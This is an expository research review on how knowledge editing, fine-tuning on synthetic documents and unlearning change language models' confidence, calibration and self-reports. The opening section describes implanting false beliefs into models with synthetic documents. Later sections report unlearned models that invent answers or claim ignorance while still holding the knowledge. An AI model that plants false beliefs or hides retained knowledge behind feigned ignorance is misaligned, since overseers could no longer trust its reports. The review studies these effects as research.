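A deeply held belief is only desirable if the evidence for it is good. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims tended to be easier to implant when the original model gave the false answer a higher probability. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A Bayesian would behave in roughly the same way, needing more evidence to accept a less likely claim.

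The quality of the evidence mattered much less. When the researchers added a notice to every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, training instilled the plausible claims almost as well as before and was less effective only for the absurd ones. Replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known, credible ones made no difference. Yet when asked directly, the models easily identified documents carrying the notice as untrustworthy, so their ability to judge a source apparently had little effect on what they learned from it.

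Evidence in the prompt had a much stronger effect. When the model appeared to find a web page contradicting an implanted claim, it became much less likely to repeat the claim. But a page supporting the false claim had a similar effect on the original model, making it less likely to state the correct fact. Giving up an implanted claim in this situation therefore shows that models defer to documents in the prompt, and is only weak evidence of how firmly they held the claim.

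These tests measure how often a model's replies favour the claim, leaving out ambiguous replies, but not how confident the model is in each reply. A small follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, comes closer by using a probe to estimate how true the model considers a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 was trained on false baking advice, its score for the implanted claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while its score for related statements barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.45. For the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and the score for related statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60. Training on the same kind of material can therefore leave a model undecided about one claim and nearly certain of another. The post covers only three claims, too few to show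 why this happens, and a probe's output is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

### Hidden instability after a single edit

Researchers can check how much a model's answers vary instead of comparing its confidence with its accuracy. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the input in controlled ways and used samples of the model's answers to estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more knowledge would not remove, for instance because a question has several acceptable answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps or conflicts in the model's knowledge.

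Both increased after editing, across several models, datasets and editing methods. The usual tests can miss this because an edited model may give the new answer, and its answers about the sampled unedited facts may stay the same, even though its answers around the edit have become less stable.

Gu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the instability. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT choose a weight change by least squares, minimising the total squared error over the facts to be changed and a set of activations to be preserved. Gu and colleagues show that such a change generally affects unrelated activations too, and that this interference builds up as edits accumulate. Other methods that change the weights also increased uncertainty, so least squares can't be the only cause.

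Other papers also conclude that the usual tests overstate how well editing works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time under conditions closer to real use, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that requiring a method to produce a target answer with the smallest possible change encourages shortcuts that don't use the meaning of the fact.

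However, greater uncertainty after an edit is sometimes reasonable. If a model was trained on thousands of documents that put the Space Needle in Seattle, one unsupported statement that it is in London should make the model less sure of the answer. Gu and colleagues' method can detect that an edit has created a conflict, but whether the added doubt is reasonable depends on the evidence for the edit. A model that becomes less certain is also not necessarily underconfident, because its accuracy might have fallen just as much.

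### One edit, several verdicts

Nobody has yet applied all these measures to the same edit. The experiments suggest that a method like ROME would produce the following results for a true edit to one fact, such as a company's move from Leeds to Oslo.

| Measure | Question about the edit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Does the model answer "Oslo" to the prompt used for the edit? | Nearly always |
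| Signed calibration | Is its confidence in "Oslo" as high as its accuracy? | Too low, especially when the question is reworded |
| Related facts | Does it change its answer about which country's law applies to the office? | Often not |
| Challenge | Does it keep to "Oslo" when told to doubt its training? | Probably not, though the evidence comes from more complex claims |
| Uncertainty | Do its answers vary more than before? | Yes |

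The model could therefore be underconfident about the new address and overconfident about facts that depended on the old one. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the edited model's probabilities became much more accurate for the edited facts and much less accurate for the related facts that should have changed. A calibration score that covers only the edited fact would not reflect this overconfidence. Raising the model's confidence in "Oslo" would improve that score, but the model might still say that British employment law applies to the office.

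The challenge test needs even more care, because a developer wants the model to defend "Oslo" against a mistaken user but give it up if the company moves again. Slocum and colleagues tested how well false claims survive correct objections, so a high score in their experiments means a model kept an error despite good arguments. To find out whether a model's confidence follows the evidence, researchers would need to implant both true and false claims, then challenge each with both good and bad arguments.

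## A thousand edits and the choice between memory and documents

A developer who keeps a model current by editing will make hundreds or thousands of changes to the same weights, which can ruin the model. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models, using eight tasks that included reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Scores fell as edits accumulated, and with one early method a single edit reduced them almost to zero. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models replied to everything with an empty string or random characters.

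The edits themselves also often fail. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row under realistic conditions, all methods but one gave the new answer only 9.3% of the time on average.

Even one edit can damage related facts. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. They then edited single facts with ROME. The models kept at least 99% of the facts that shared a relation with the edited one, but only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject. By analogy, changing a company's location from Leeds to Oslo could change the model's answer about who founded it, while leaving its answers about other companies' locations intact. ROME finds a fact by its subject, so an edit tends to affect the model's other facts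 about that subject. A developer who checked only the locations of other companies would miss nearly all of this damage.

### Why models collapse, and some that don't

Repeated editing can make a model collapse suddenly. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Little changed for about ten rounds. Then both the edits and the model's general abilities deteriorated, and by the twentieth round almost nothing was left of either.

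Each weight matrix can be split into independent directions and these ranked by strength. The strongest directions, which made up 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 63% of the original model's performance on language tasks. Repeated editing gradually rotated these directions until they were nearly at right angles to where they started. Blocking the part of each edit that affected them kept models working for up to 20,000 edits.

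Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, suspect that the harm comes instead from changes in the weak directions, where a model's activations normally hardly vary. Their hypothesis, which they call falsifiable, is that even a small change there is relatively large, and that such distortions add up. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is some evidence against it, because random noise of a fixed size did far more harm in the strong directions than in the weak ones. But Zhang and colleagues analysed weights, whereas Ren and colleagues analysed activations, so the two accounts may not directly conflict.

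Some recent methods avoid collapse. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that rescale each change using running averages from all earlier edits. Three such editors roughly preserved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on five language tasks over 30,000 edits, while scores fell quickly with other methods. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the collapse returned.

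All these experiments test a model's answers. A model could pass them all and still have become worse at judging which of its answers to rely on.

### Memory against a passage

Many deployed models answer using documents that a retriever, a program that searches for relevant passages, has added to the prompt. When a passage contradicts the model's memory, the model has to rely on one or the other. A sensible choice depends partly on how reliable its memory of that fact is, so this is a practical use of self-knowledge. *ClashEval* (2024) relates the choice to the model's confidence in its own answer and to how far the passage departs from the correct answer.

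Unedited models often choose badly between memory and documents. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a test in which models were given wrong passages for questions they had answered correctly without any passage. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, a Qwen model was right only 8.2% of the time and a Llama model 12.0%.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether a thousand edits change this choice for facts that nobody edited. The measure is a difference in log probability, or log odds:

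margin = ln P(passage's answer) − ln P(remembered answer)

Suppose a model remembers that a museum is in Vienna, and a passage puts it in Prague. If the model gives Prague a probability of 0.6 and Vienna 0.2, the margin is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or 1.10, and the model favours the passage. If the probabilities are swapped, the margin is −1.10 and the model favours its memory. Anand kept the question, the passage and both answers the same before and after editing, so only the change in weights could affect the margin.

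Each fact came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory. The other three all gave the same contradicting answer, presented as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim with unsupported authority. This design distinguishes a model that trusts documents more in general from one that has become worse at telling documents apart. But the three contradicting passages differ only in their wording, so the experiment tests whether the model responds to how a passage presents a claim, not whether it can weigh better evidence, such as a second source.

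### Why the average hides the change

An average margin can stay the same while the individual margins change a lot. Suppose a false passage gives a margin of −20 for one fact, where the model holds firmly to its memory, and +6 for another, where it follows the passage. After editing, the margins are −8 and −6. One rose by 12 and the other fell by 12, so the average is still −7, but the model now treats two very different cases almost alike.

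A pilot with LoRA showed a similar pattern. After 1,000 edits, the average margin on plain false claims had fallen by 2.70, but the median change was a fall of 6.06, because some strongly negative margins had risen and offset part of the general fall. The model followed the passage in a larger share of cases, which would normally suggest more reliance on documents, even though the typical margin had moved towards memory. The margins also varied less between facts, with their standard deviation falling from 12.08 to 5.56. Anand therefore reports the ratio of the standard deviation after editing to the one before, here 0.46.

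A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every margin would leave the choices and their ranking unchanged, much like update A in the first section. Checking whether the choices have become less dependable requires measuring how well the margins separate good choices from bad ones.

### The risk curve

Suppose a system accepts only the model's most confident choices and leaves the rest to a person. Confidence here is the absolute value of the margin. An evaluator ranks the choices from most to least confident, accepts the top few, and calculates the share of those that are wrong. Repeating this for larger groups gives a curve of error rate against the share of choices accepted. For a model with good self-knowledge, the curve starts low and rises as the system accepts less certain choices.

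The area under the curve summarises it in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N choices:

area = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (error rate among the *i* most confident choices), for *i* from 1 to N

When one of four choices is wrong, accuracy is 75%, but the area depends on the wrong choice's margin. If that margin is the smallest, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. If it is the largest, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.52.

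More wrong choices increase the area even if the ranking is no worse, so Anand's claim that the area changes only when editing reorders the facts by confidence is too strong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that the area mixes accuracy with ranking and gives too much weight to confident errors. In the example, a single error counts more than eight times as much at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all N choices instead, which weights errors more evenly. Anand doesn't report that version, so a few very confident errors could account for much of a change in area.

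### A thousand edits to Qwen

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts. The test facts shared no subject with the edits, which rules out the kind of damage that Takahashi and colleagues found. Anand started with 500 candidate facts and kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three prompts.

Anand ran LoRA with two groups of settings, one aggressive and one cautious, and compared it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Anand measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

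| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins (1 = unchanged) | Rise in area under risk curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random changes of equal size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

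Cautious LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, but the area rose about twenty times as much as after random changes. Among the most confident quarter of choices, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A cautious system accepts exactly those choices, so it would let these errors through, and a confidence cut-off chosen before the edits would be out of date. Overall error rose much less, and Anand estimates that accuracy alone understates the harm by a factor of about three.

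Checking calibration on MMLU would not have revealed the problem either, because expected calibration error only went from 0.296 to 0.299 with cautious LoRA. The finding also differs from that of Hasegawa and colleagues, who measured underconfidence about the edited facts.

Of the two main methods, cautious LoRA moved the margin towards the model's memory by a median of 8.47, while MEMIT moved it towards the passages by 1.69. The area rose by about 0.10 in both cases. Telling a model to trust documents more, or less, would therefore be unlikely to work for both methods.

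### General damage or a specific loss

The exact match on MMLU is weak evidence that cautious LoRA did no general damage. Every reported score is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. The sampling error on a single score would then be about 2.4 points, and one set of random changes even raised the score to 64.5%. The test could have missed some damage, and the tripling of perplexity suggests that it did.

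To find out how much general damage matters, Anand applied random changes at five levels of severity. The most severe cut MMLU to 37.25% and raised the area by 0.088, a smaller increase than either cautious LoRA or MEMIT caused. It raised perplexity to 26.0, close to the 29.0 for cautious LoRA. General damage therefore explains almost none of LoRA's effect when severity is measured by MMLU, but when it is measured by perplexity, random damage of similar severity produces about four fifths of the effect.

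MEMIT provides better evidence than LoRA of a specific loss rather than ordinary damage, although Anand gives LoRA more prominence. MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly and lowered the MMLU score by about two points. Random changes that did a little more damage on both measures left the spread of margins much closer to normal. On plain false claims, the ratio was 0.37 lower for MEMIT than for the random changes (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45). The gap also appeared for the other two contradicting passages, but not clearly for passages that agreed with the model's memory. However, the random changes reproduced most of MEMIT's shift towards trusting passages, so that shift may be ordinary damage.

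Another control used the same editing procedure but gave each fact a different fact's answer. With 100 aggressive LoRA edits, this shrank the spread as much as the real edits did, to about half its original size. Anand concluded that the aggressive LoRA result was an artifact of fine-tuning and removed it from the main findings. At 1,000 edits, the mismatched answers damaged the model too badly for the control to be informative. Anand reports no such control for cautious LoRA, whose result might also be an artifact of fine-tuning. If so, the problem would be wider for developers, since ordinary fine-tuning could also cause it.

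The edits may also have weakened the model's memory of some of the 174 facts. The margin depends on both the strength of the memory and the influence of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, and Anand doesn't report how well the edited models answered these questions without a passage. If their memories had become less reliable, following the passage more often might have been sensible. Measuring the probabilities of both answers without a passage, before and after editing, would help separate the explanations.

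### How far the result repeats

The effect appeared with reworded questions, with test facts that shared neither a subject nor a relation with the edits, and with a second dataset, ZsRE, though only 66 ZsRE facts passed the filter. In each case, cautious LoRA raised the area by between 0.07 and 0.14, while random changes raised it by less than 0.002.

Anand also varied the order of the edits. On Qwen, two orders of the MEMIT edits gave similar rises, 0.102 and 0.107. On a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, three orders of the same 1,000 cautious LoRA edits gave rises of 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047. All three were far above those from the random changes, so the effect seems real there, but its size is uncertain. The table of checkpoints lists only one order for cautious LoRA on Qwen, so the prominent figure of 0.107 might have been quite different with another order.

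### No single layer to repair

Anand saved the change that MEMIT made to each of five layers, then added these changes back to the original model in different combinations. Adding all five reduced the spread of margins to 0.62 times its original size, while adding any one alone left it at 0.97 to 1.03 times. Leaving out any one of the five only partly restored the spread, to 0.79 to 0.85 times its original size.

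The damage therefore comes from the changes acting together. A developer who tested the layers one at a time would conclude that each was harmless, and undoing the change to one layer would repair only about half the loss. This test measured only the spread, not the risk curve, so it doesn't show how much of the model's judgement would return.

### With real retrieval

The margin compares two fixed answers, whereas a deployed model writes its own. Anand therefore built a collection with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. A retriever picked three documents for each question, and every version of the model received the same three. Accuracy was 59.2% for the unedited model, 47.1% after cautious LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT.

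This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond the two-answer test, but the figures don't predict performance in ordinary use. Every question brought up all three competing documents, and most real searches would involve less conflict. The unedited model also got two fifths of the questions wrong, even though it knew all the answers without documents.

Anand reports that the rise in area correctly ranked five versions of the model by their accuracy in this test. Five versions is a small sample, and more edits would tend to worsen both measures. The rise in area also puts the two main results in the wrong order, since cautious LoRA had a slightly larger rise but slightly higher accuracy. The difference in accuracy is small, about three questions if the test used all 174 facts.

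Predicting which facts would fail was harder. For cautious LoRA, the margin after editing separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.70, while the model's confidence before editing was barely better than chance at 0.52. For MEMIT, confidence before editing was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.51 for the margin after editing. A developer could use the margin as a warning about a whole model, but it isn't reliable enough to pick out the answers that need checking.

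### Broken models with perfect edit scores

Three of the five model-method pairings that Anand counts fell to about 25% on MMLU, the level of random guessing. They were AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Throughout, the edit success score stayed at 1.00 and the check on unrelated facts looked normal.

The way researchers score edits probably explains the perfect result. In the common version, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A broken model passes if it gives the new answer, "Syria", a probability of 0.002 and the old answer, "United States", 0.001, although it would output neither. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) required the new answer to be the model's top prediction. Under this stricter rule, AlphaEdit's success on LLaMA3 and its score on unrelated facts both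 fell to zero after 10,000 edits made one at a time.

Those results also suggest that "three of five" depends heavily on the settings. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit did much better when it made the same 10,000 edits in larger batches, which means fewer separate changes to the weights. In Anand's tests of AlphaEdit on Qwen, the MMLU score after 1,000 edits was 22.75% with batches of 50 and 57.5% with batches of 200. Of three runs that differed only in the order of the edits, two ended near chance and the third at 51.75%. Anand also used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which activations the locate-and-edit methods should preserve. This might have made both methods less stable, so the collapses don't quite test the published settings.

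Developers can avoid these risks by storing new facts outside the model. Ren and colleagues compared editing methods with SCR, a simple system that retrieves stored facts and puts them in the prompt. After a long series of edits to a reasoning model, SCR averaged 60.2 out of 100 across four editing tests, while AlphaEdit, the best method that changed weights, averaged 24.2. SCR doesn't change how the model chooses between memory and documents. But it works only if the model accepts the retrieved facts, and the unedited models in *Don't Pick a Winner* accepted wrong passages about nine times in ten.

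## Whether a model that has unlearned a fact knows that it no longer knows it

When an update removes a fact from a model, the model should also become less confident that it knows that fact. Few researchers have checked whether it does. According to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), earlier work mostly judged unlearning by whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, rather than by the model's uncertainty.

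The natural standard is that the model should treat the fact as one it was never taught. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, express this with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy after unlearning ≈ entropy of a model trained on the same data without the fact

Entropy is −Σ p × ln p, summed over the answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally probable.

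This standard doesn't guarantee an honest reply, because a model that was never taught a fact may make up an answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested a model trained on only some of the invented authors in TOFU. GPT-4o judged that the model made up answers to 74% of the questions about the authors it had never seen. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, therefore set a stricter goal, which they call honest ignorance. The model should not favor the removed answer over the alternatives or rank it last. It should also admit that it lacks the information and still answer everything else.

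### Four outcomes for one fact

One fact that Sun and colleagues removed was that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, Germany. The table shows four possible results, with made-up probabilities for a multiple-choice question about his birthplace.

| Outcome | Reply to the open question | Vienna | Rantzau | Berlin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ignorance | "I have no information about him" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
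| Confident invention | "Berlin" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Masked knowledge | "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Unusual avoidance | "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

All four replies would pass a test that only checks whether "Rantzau" has disappeared. The last two would also pass a test for an admission of ignorance, but the invented answer would fail it.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to spread its probability evenly over the options in multiple-choice questions about people it was meant to forget. It then declined 92.7% of open questions about them. A model trained with an older method, which overwrites a person's details with those of other people, declined only 9.2%. It claimed that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany and placed the village of Rantzau in New York state. When it had to answer yes or no, it said yes to every question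 about the people it was meant to forget.

The 92.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model declined to write about the person. On five-option questions, the model's entropy was 1.61, the highest possible value, which means it gave each option equal probability. A model that had never heard of Wattenbach would probably lean towards German places because of his name, so equal probabilities may be a sign of unlearning.

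### Testing unlearned models for honesty

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. It defines unlearning as honest if the model stays useful and honest about what it should retain, has really lost the target knowledge, and admits this consistently. A model fails if it confidently reproduces the removed knowledge, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance once but stops admitting it when someone rephrases or gently repeats the question.

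They compared nine methods, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr, using questions about hazardous biology. The methods fall into three families:

- **Refusal training** fine-tunes the model to decline the questions. The version tested was IDK+AP, which also trains the model to keep answering other questions.
- **Randomising methods** disrupt what the model computes when it reads the unwanted material. RMU, for example, pushes its internal activations towards a random direction.
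- **Gradient-ascent methods** reverse ordinary training and make the right answer less probable. NPO is a widely used variant that measures the fall against a frozen copy of the original model.

The researchers used multiple-choice accuracy to measure how much knowledge was left, with guessing expected to score 25%. For open questions, they counted how often the model refused or admitted uncertainty, then asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted a refusal as maintained if the model said yes or declined again.

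| Model | Refused at first | Still refused after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR, a variant of RMU | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| ME+GD, which trains for high entropy | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU was among the best unlearning methods at removing knowledge while keeping the model useful, but the resulting model's answers expressed ignorance no more often than the original's. When asked about a withdrawn painkiller, it produced a made-up description of the drug.

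Refusal training had the opposite problem. On a second model, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another, IDK+AP raised refusals from 5.9% to 15.0%, but multiple-choice accuracy only fell from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model had learned to decline questions it could still answer. It maintained only 35% of its refusals in the follow-up.

The accuracy figures are good evidence of masking, but the follow-up result is harder to interpret. The training examples taught the model to say that it could not provide information about biological weapons, which is a policy refusal rather than a claim of ignorance. If someone then asks the model whether it is sure it doesn't know, "no" may be the honest answer. The survival rate could therefore be low partly because the follow-up question doesn't match the refusals.

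### A preference for the last option

Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, and models trained with gradient ascent often chose it. To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, they replaced the option's text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. The second model, when trained with NPO, chose the fifth option 71.0% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 71.1% of the time when it was about the weather.

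Another variant, NPO+SAM, chose the last option 57.14% of the time with either text, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points across prompt formats. The same figures would result if the model always chose it in four of the seven formats and never in the other three. When the options were shuffled on Zephyr, NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The original model chose them 9.9% and 3.7% of the time, so its choices at least depended on what the option meant.

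Unlearning also badly damaged these models. After NPO, Zephyr's correct answers on a general knowledge test fell from 1,591 to 53. The entropy of its first output token dropped sharply, with most of the probability on a few rare or irrelevant tokens. Low entropy, which normally suggests that a model knows the answer, was therefore misleading here.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. It raises −ln(p), where p is the probability of the removed answer. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises this from 4.6 to 9.2, and cutting it further always raises it more. Gu and colleagues argue that NPO has the same flaw, but the formula they give for its loss contradicts them:

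loss = (2 ÷ β) × ln(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a setting. The loss approaches zero as p falls, so the pressure to lower p fades, but slowly. With β at 0.1, about a quarter of the initial pressure remains when the answer has become almost 500 million times less probable.

### Teaching the model to report the loss

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, starts with a model that has already been through RMU or a similar method. The researchers ask it 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, and average its internal activations just before it declines. They then train it so that its activations on the unwanted material move towards this average, r, instead of a random direction:

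loss = average of ‖activation − c × r‖²

The constant c sets the strength. The training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

Applying ReVa after RMU raised first-round refusals from 1.4% to 60.9%. Multiple-choice accuracy was 30.6%, and general abilities were almost unchanged. When ReVa was applied without RMU first, the model refused only 2.4% of questions and kept its full accuracy of about 65%.

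The improvement is partial. In a longer test, refusals fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth, and the model seldom chose "I don't know" in multiple-choice questions. The comparison with refusal training also gives ReVa some advantage, because ReVa's refusals come from questions the model couldn't answer and so fit the follow-up better. None of the tests measures how often the model declines harmless biology questions, so it may have learned to decline a topic rather than to recognise which facts it has lost.

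### Comparison with models never taught the facts

Gu and colleagues lacked a model that had never learned the hazardous material. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models for invented facts, the birth cities of 108 fictional people, chosen from 12 real cities. Kaleem taught all the facts to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, then removed the facts about 48 people. The comparison models were trained only on the other 60. Another 48 people, whom no model had learned about, served as a control for general damage.

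Kaleem also froze the lower layers during unlearning to build models that were certain to retain the facts without stating them. Their answers were almost indistinguishable from those of the never-taught models, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, so a test based only on answers would have missed the retained knowledge.

The unlearned models did differ from never-taught models in the probability they gave the removed answer. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rank the true city far below other cities, but every unlearned model did. The table gives the change in log probability relative to a never-taught model, where a fall of 2.3 makes an answer ten times less probable.

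| Unlearned model | People no model was taught | Additional fall for removed facts | Total for removed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO (2 runs) | −15.9 to −16.8 | −7.8 to −9.7 | −23.7 to −26.5 |
| Qwen3, NPO (3 runs) | −10.0 to −14.6 | −13.2 to −31.5 | −23.2 to −46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3, facts known to be hidden (3 runs) | −13.4 to −21.4 | −38.8 to −44.3 | −57.7 to −60.8 |

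Much of NPO's effect was general damage, since it also lowered the probability of answers about people no model had learned about. RMU's effect was smaller but almost entirely specific to the removed facts, and it made the right city about 2,400 times less probable than in the never-taught model. Suppression therefore leaves a trace in the output probabilities. Kaleem used NPO with β at 0.1, where its pressure to lower the answers' probability fades slowly, and this probably explains part of the excess suppression.

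The trace shows that a model differs from one never taught the fact, but not that the fact is still there. Kaleem's other measures gave conflicting results on whether it is. After NPO or RMU on Qwen3, probes found no more evidence of the removed cities than in a never-taught model, but a measure of how readily the models relearned the facts suggested that something remained. The models are tiny, and they completed sentences rather than answering as assistants, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would admit ignorance.

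Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, partly support the result. In 45 combinations of model and random seed, gradient ascent and NPO pushed the probability of removed answers well below its level in a retrained model. Their figure of 2.82 shows the opposite effect, although Kaleem cites it as the same one. It describes models that looked adequate on the wordings used in training but gave the answers to paraphrased questions a *higher* probability than a never-taught model would. Unlearning can therefore leave answers either too improbable or too probable, and a check on one wording may not reveal it.

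Most developers can't afford to retrain a model for this comparison, and questions about other unknown facts are not always a safe substitute. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that a model never taught the removed facts had an average loss of between about 0.5 and 2 on them, but about 8 on new questions. The style of the TOFU answers makes them partly guessable, so a model can seem to remember an author it has never seen.

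### Confidence in related facts

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to facts related to the removed one. They asked Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether statements were true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and used the entropy of the three probabilities to measure confidence. Another model then took the related facts that the tested model still held with confidence and rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly they supported the removed one. They measured the effectiveness of unlearning as the fall in this rating divided by the rating before unlearning.

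In most settings, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the test included related facts. For Qwen with NPO and LoRA, it fell from 0.39 to 0.24. In one case, the model had unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Entropy on that statement rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, out of a possible 1.58, so the model had become unsure. But on two related statements, about the firm and the building's owner, entropy rose only to 0.51 and 0.44.

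This standard is stricter than treating the fact as never taught. A model that had never seen the statement about Brookfield Place might still know the related facts, and its answer of "Unknown" would then be accurate about the statement itself. The test is better suited to privacy, where it matters whether anyone can work out the fact, than to self-knowledge.

It also depends on calibrated confidence scores. Wei and colleagues adjusted the scores with a temperature. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) later did the same for larger models, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.144 to 0.062 on Qwen3.5-27B but only from 0.077 to 0.075 on Gemma4-31B. A temperature fitted before unlearning could be wrong for the model afterwards.

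### What an "I don't know" is evidence of

A model's "I don't know" is evidence of ignorance only if the model gives that reply more often for facts it lacks than for facts it has. If a model gives it to 90% of the questions it can't answer and 2% of those it can, the reply is 45 times as likely when the model lacks the fact. Refusal training on the removed facts makes the reply uninformative for those facts, because the training rewards it whether or not the knowledge is gone.

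In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on an image-and-text model, admissions of ignorance revealed little about what the model still knew. The full method scored 4.42 out of 5 for admitting ignorance appropriately, and a version without the part that suppresses the answer scored 4.10. On questions with four options, however, the full version was right 15.8% of the time, while the other version was right 50% of the time. Even the full version fell short of the standard, because its accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. A third version, trained without examples of what to keep, declined every question about the people it was supposed to remember.

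A detailed or hesitant admission of ignorance is not necessarily better evidence that a model knows it has lost a fact. *R-TOFU* (2025), which studies models that reason in writing, used GPT-4o to write examples of hesitation and confusion for "I don't know" training. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) found that models trained to forget on request still favoured the answer internally until the final layer. The reply may also come from software outside the model. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that sometimes makes a model produce meaningless tokens when asked about removed facts, and suggests that software could replace these with "I don't know".

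In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's refusals depend on what it knows again. They compute a score called energy from the model's raw output values. It tends to be low when the model has a confident answer and high when it doesn't. They train the model to separate the energies of removed and retained material, and the system refuses when the energy crosses a threshold. Its refusals then depend on a measurement of the model's state instead of a memorised phrase. But because the training sets those energies directly, a high energy could be a learned label for removed topics rather than a sign that the knowledge is gone. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare the energies, and the probabilities of the removed answers, with those of a model that never learned the facts.

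## What updated models say about themselves and how recent their knowledge is

Like refusals, a model's other statements about itself can come from two sources. The model can compute a self-report, so that the answer depends on the abilities or habits it describes. It can also recall one from text about itself or similar models, or from its prompt.

After an update, a computed report should change along with the weights, because the model uses them to work out the answer. A recalled report stays the same until someone trains the model on a new description or rewrites the prompt. For example, a model could compute whether it recognises a basketball player from the known-entity signals described earlier, but it can only recall which company built it.

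### Predicting its own answers

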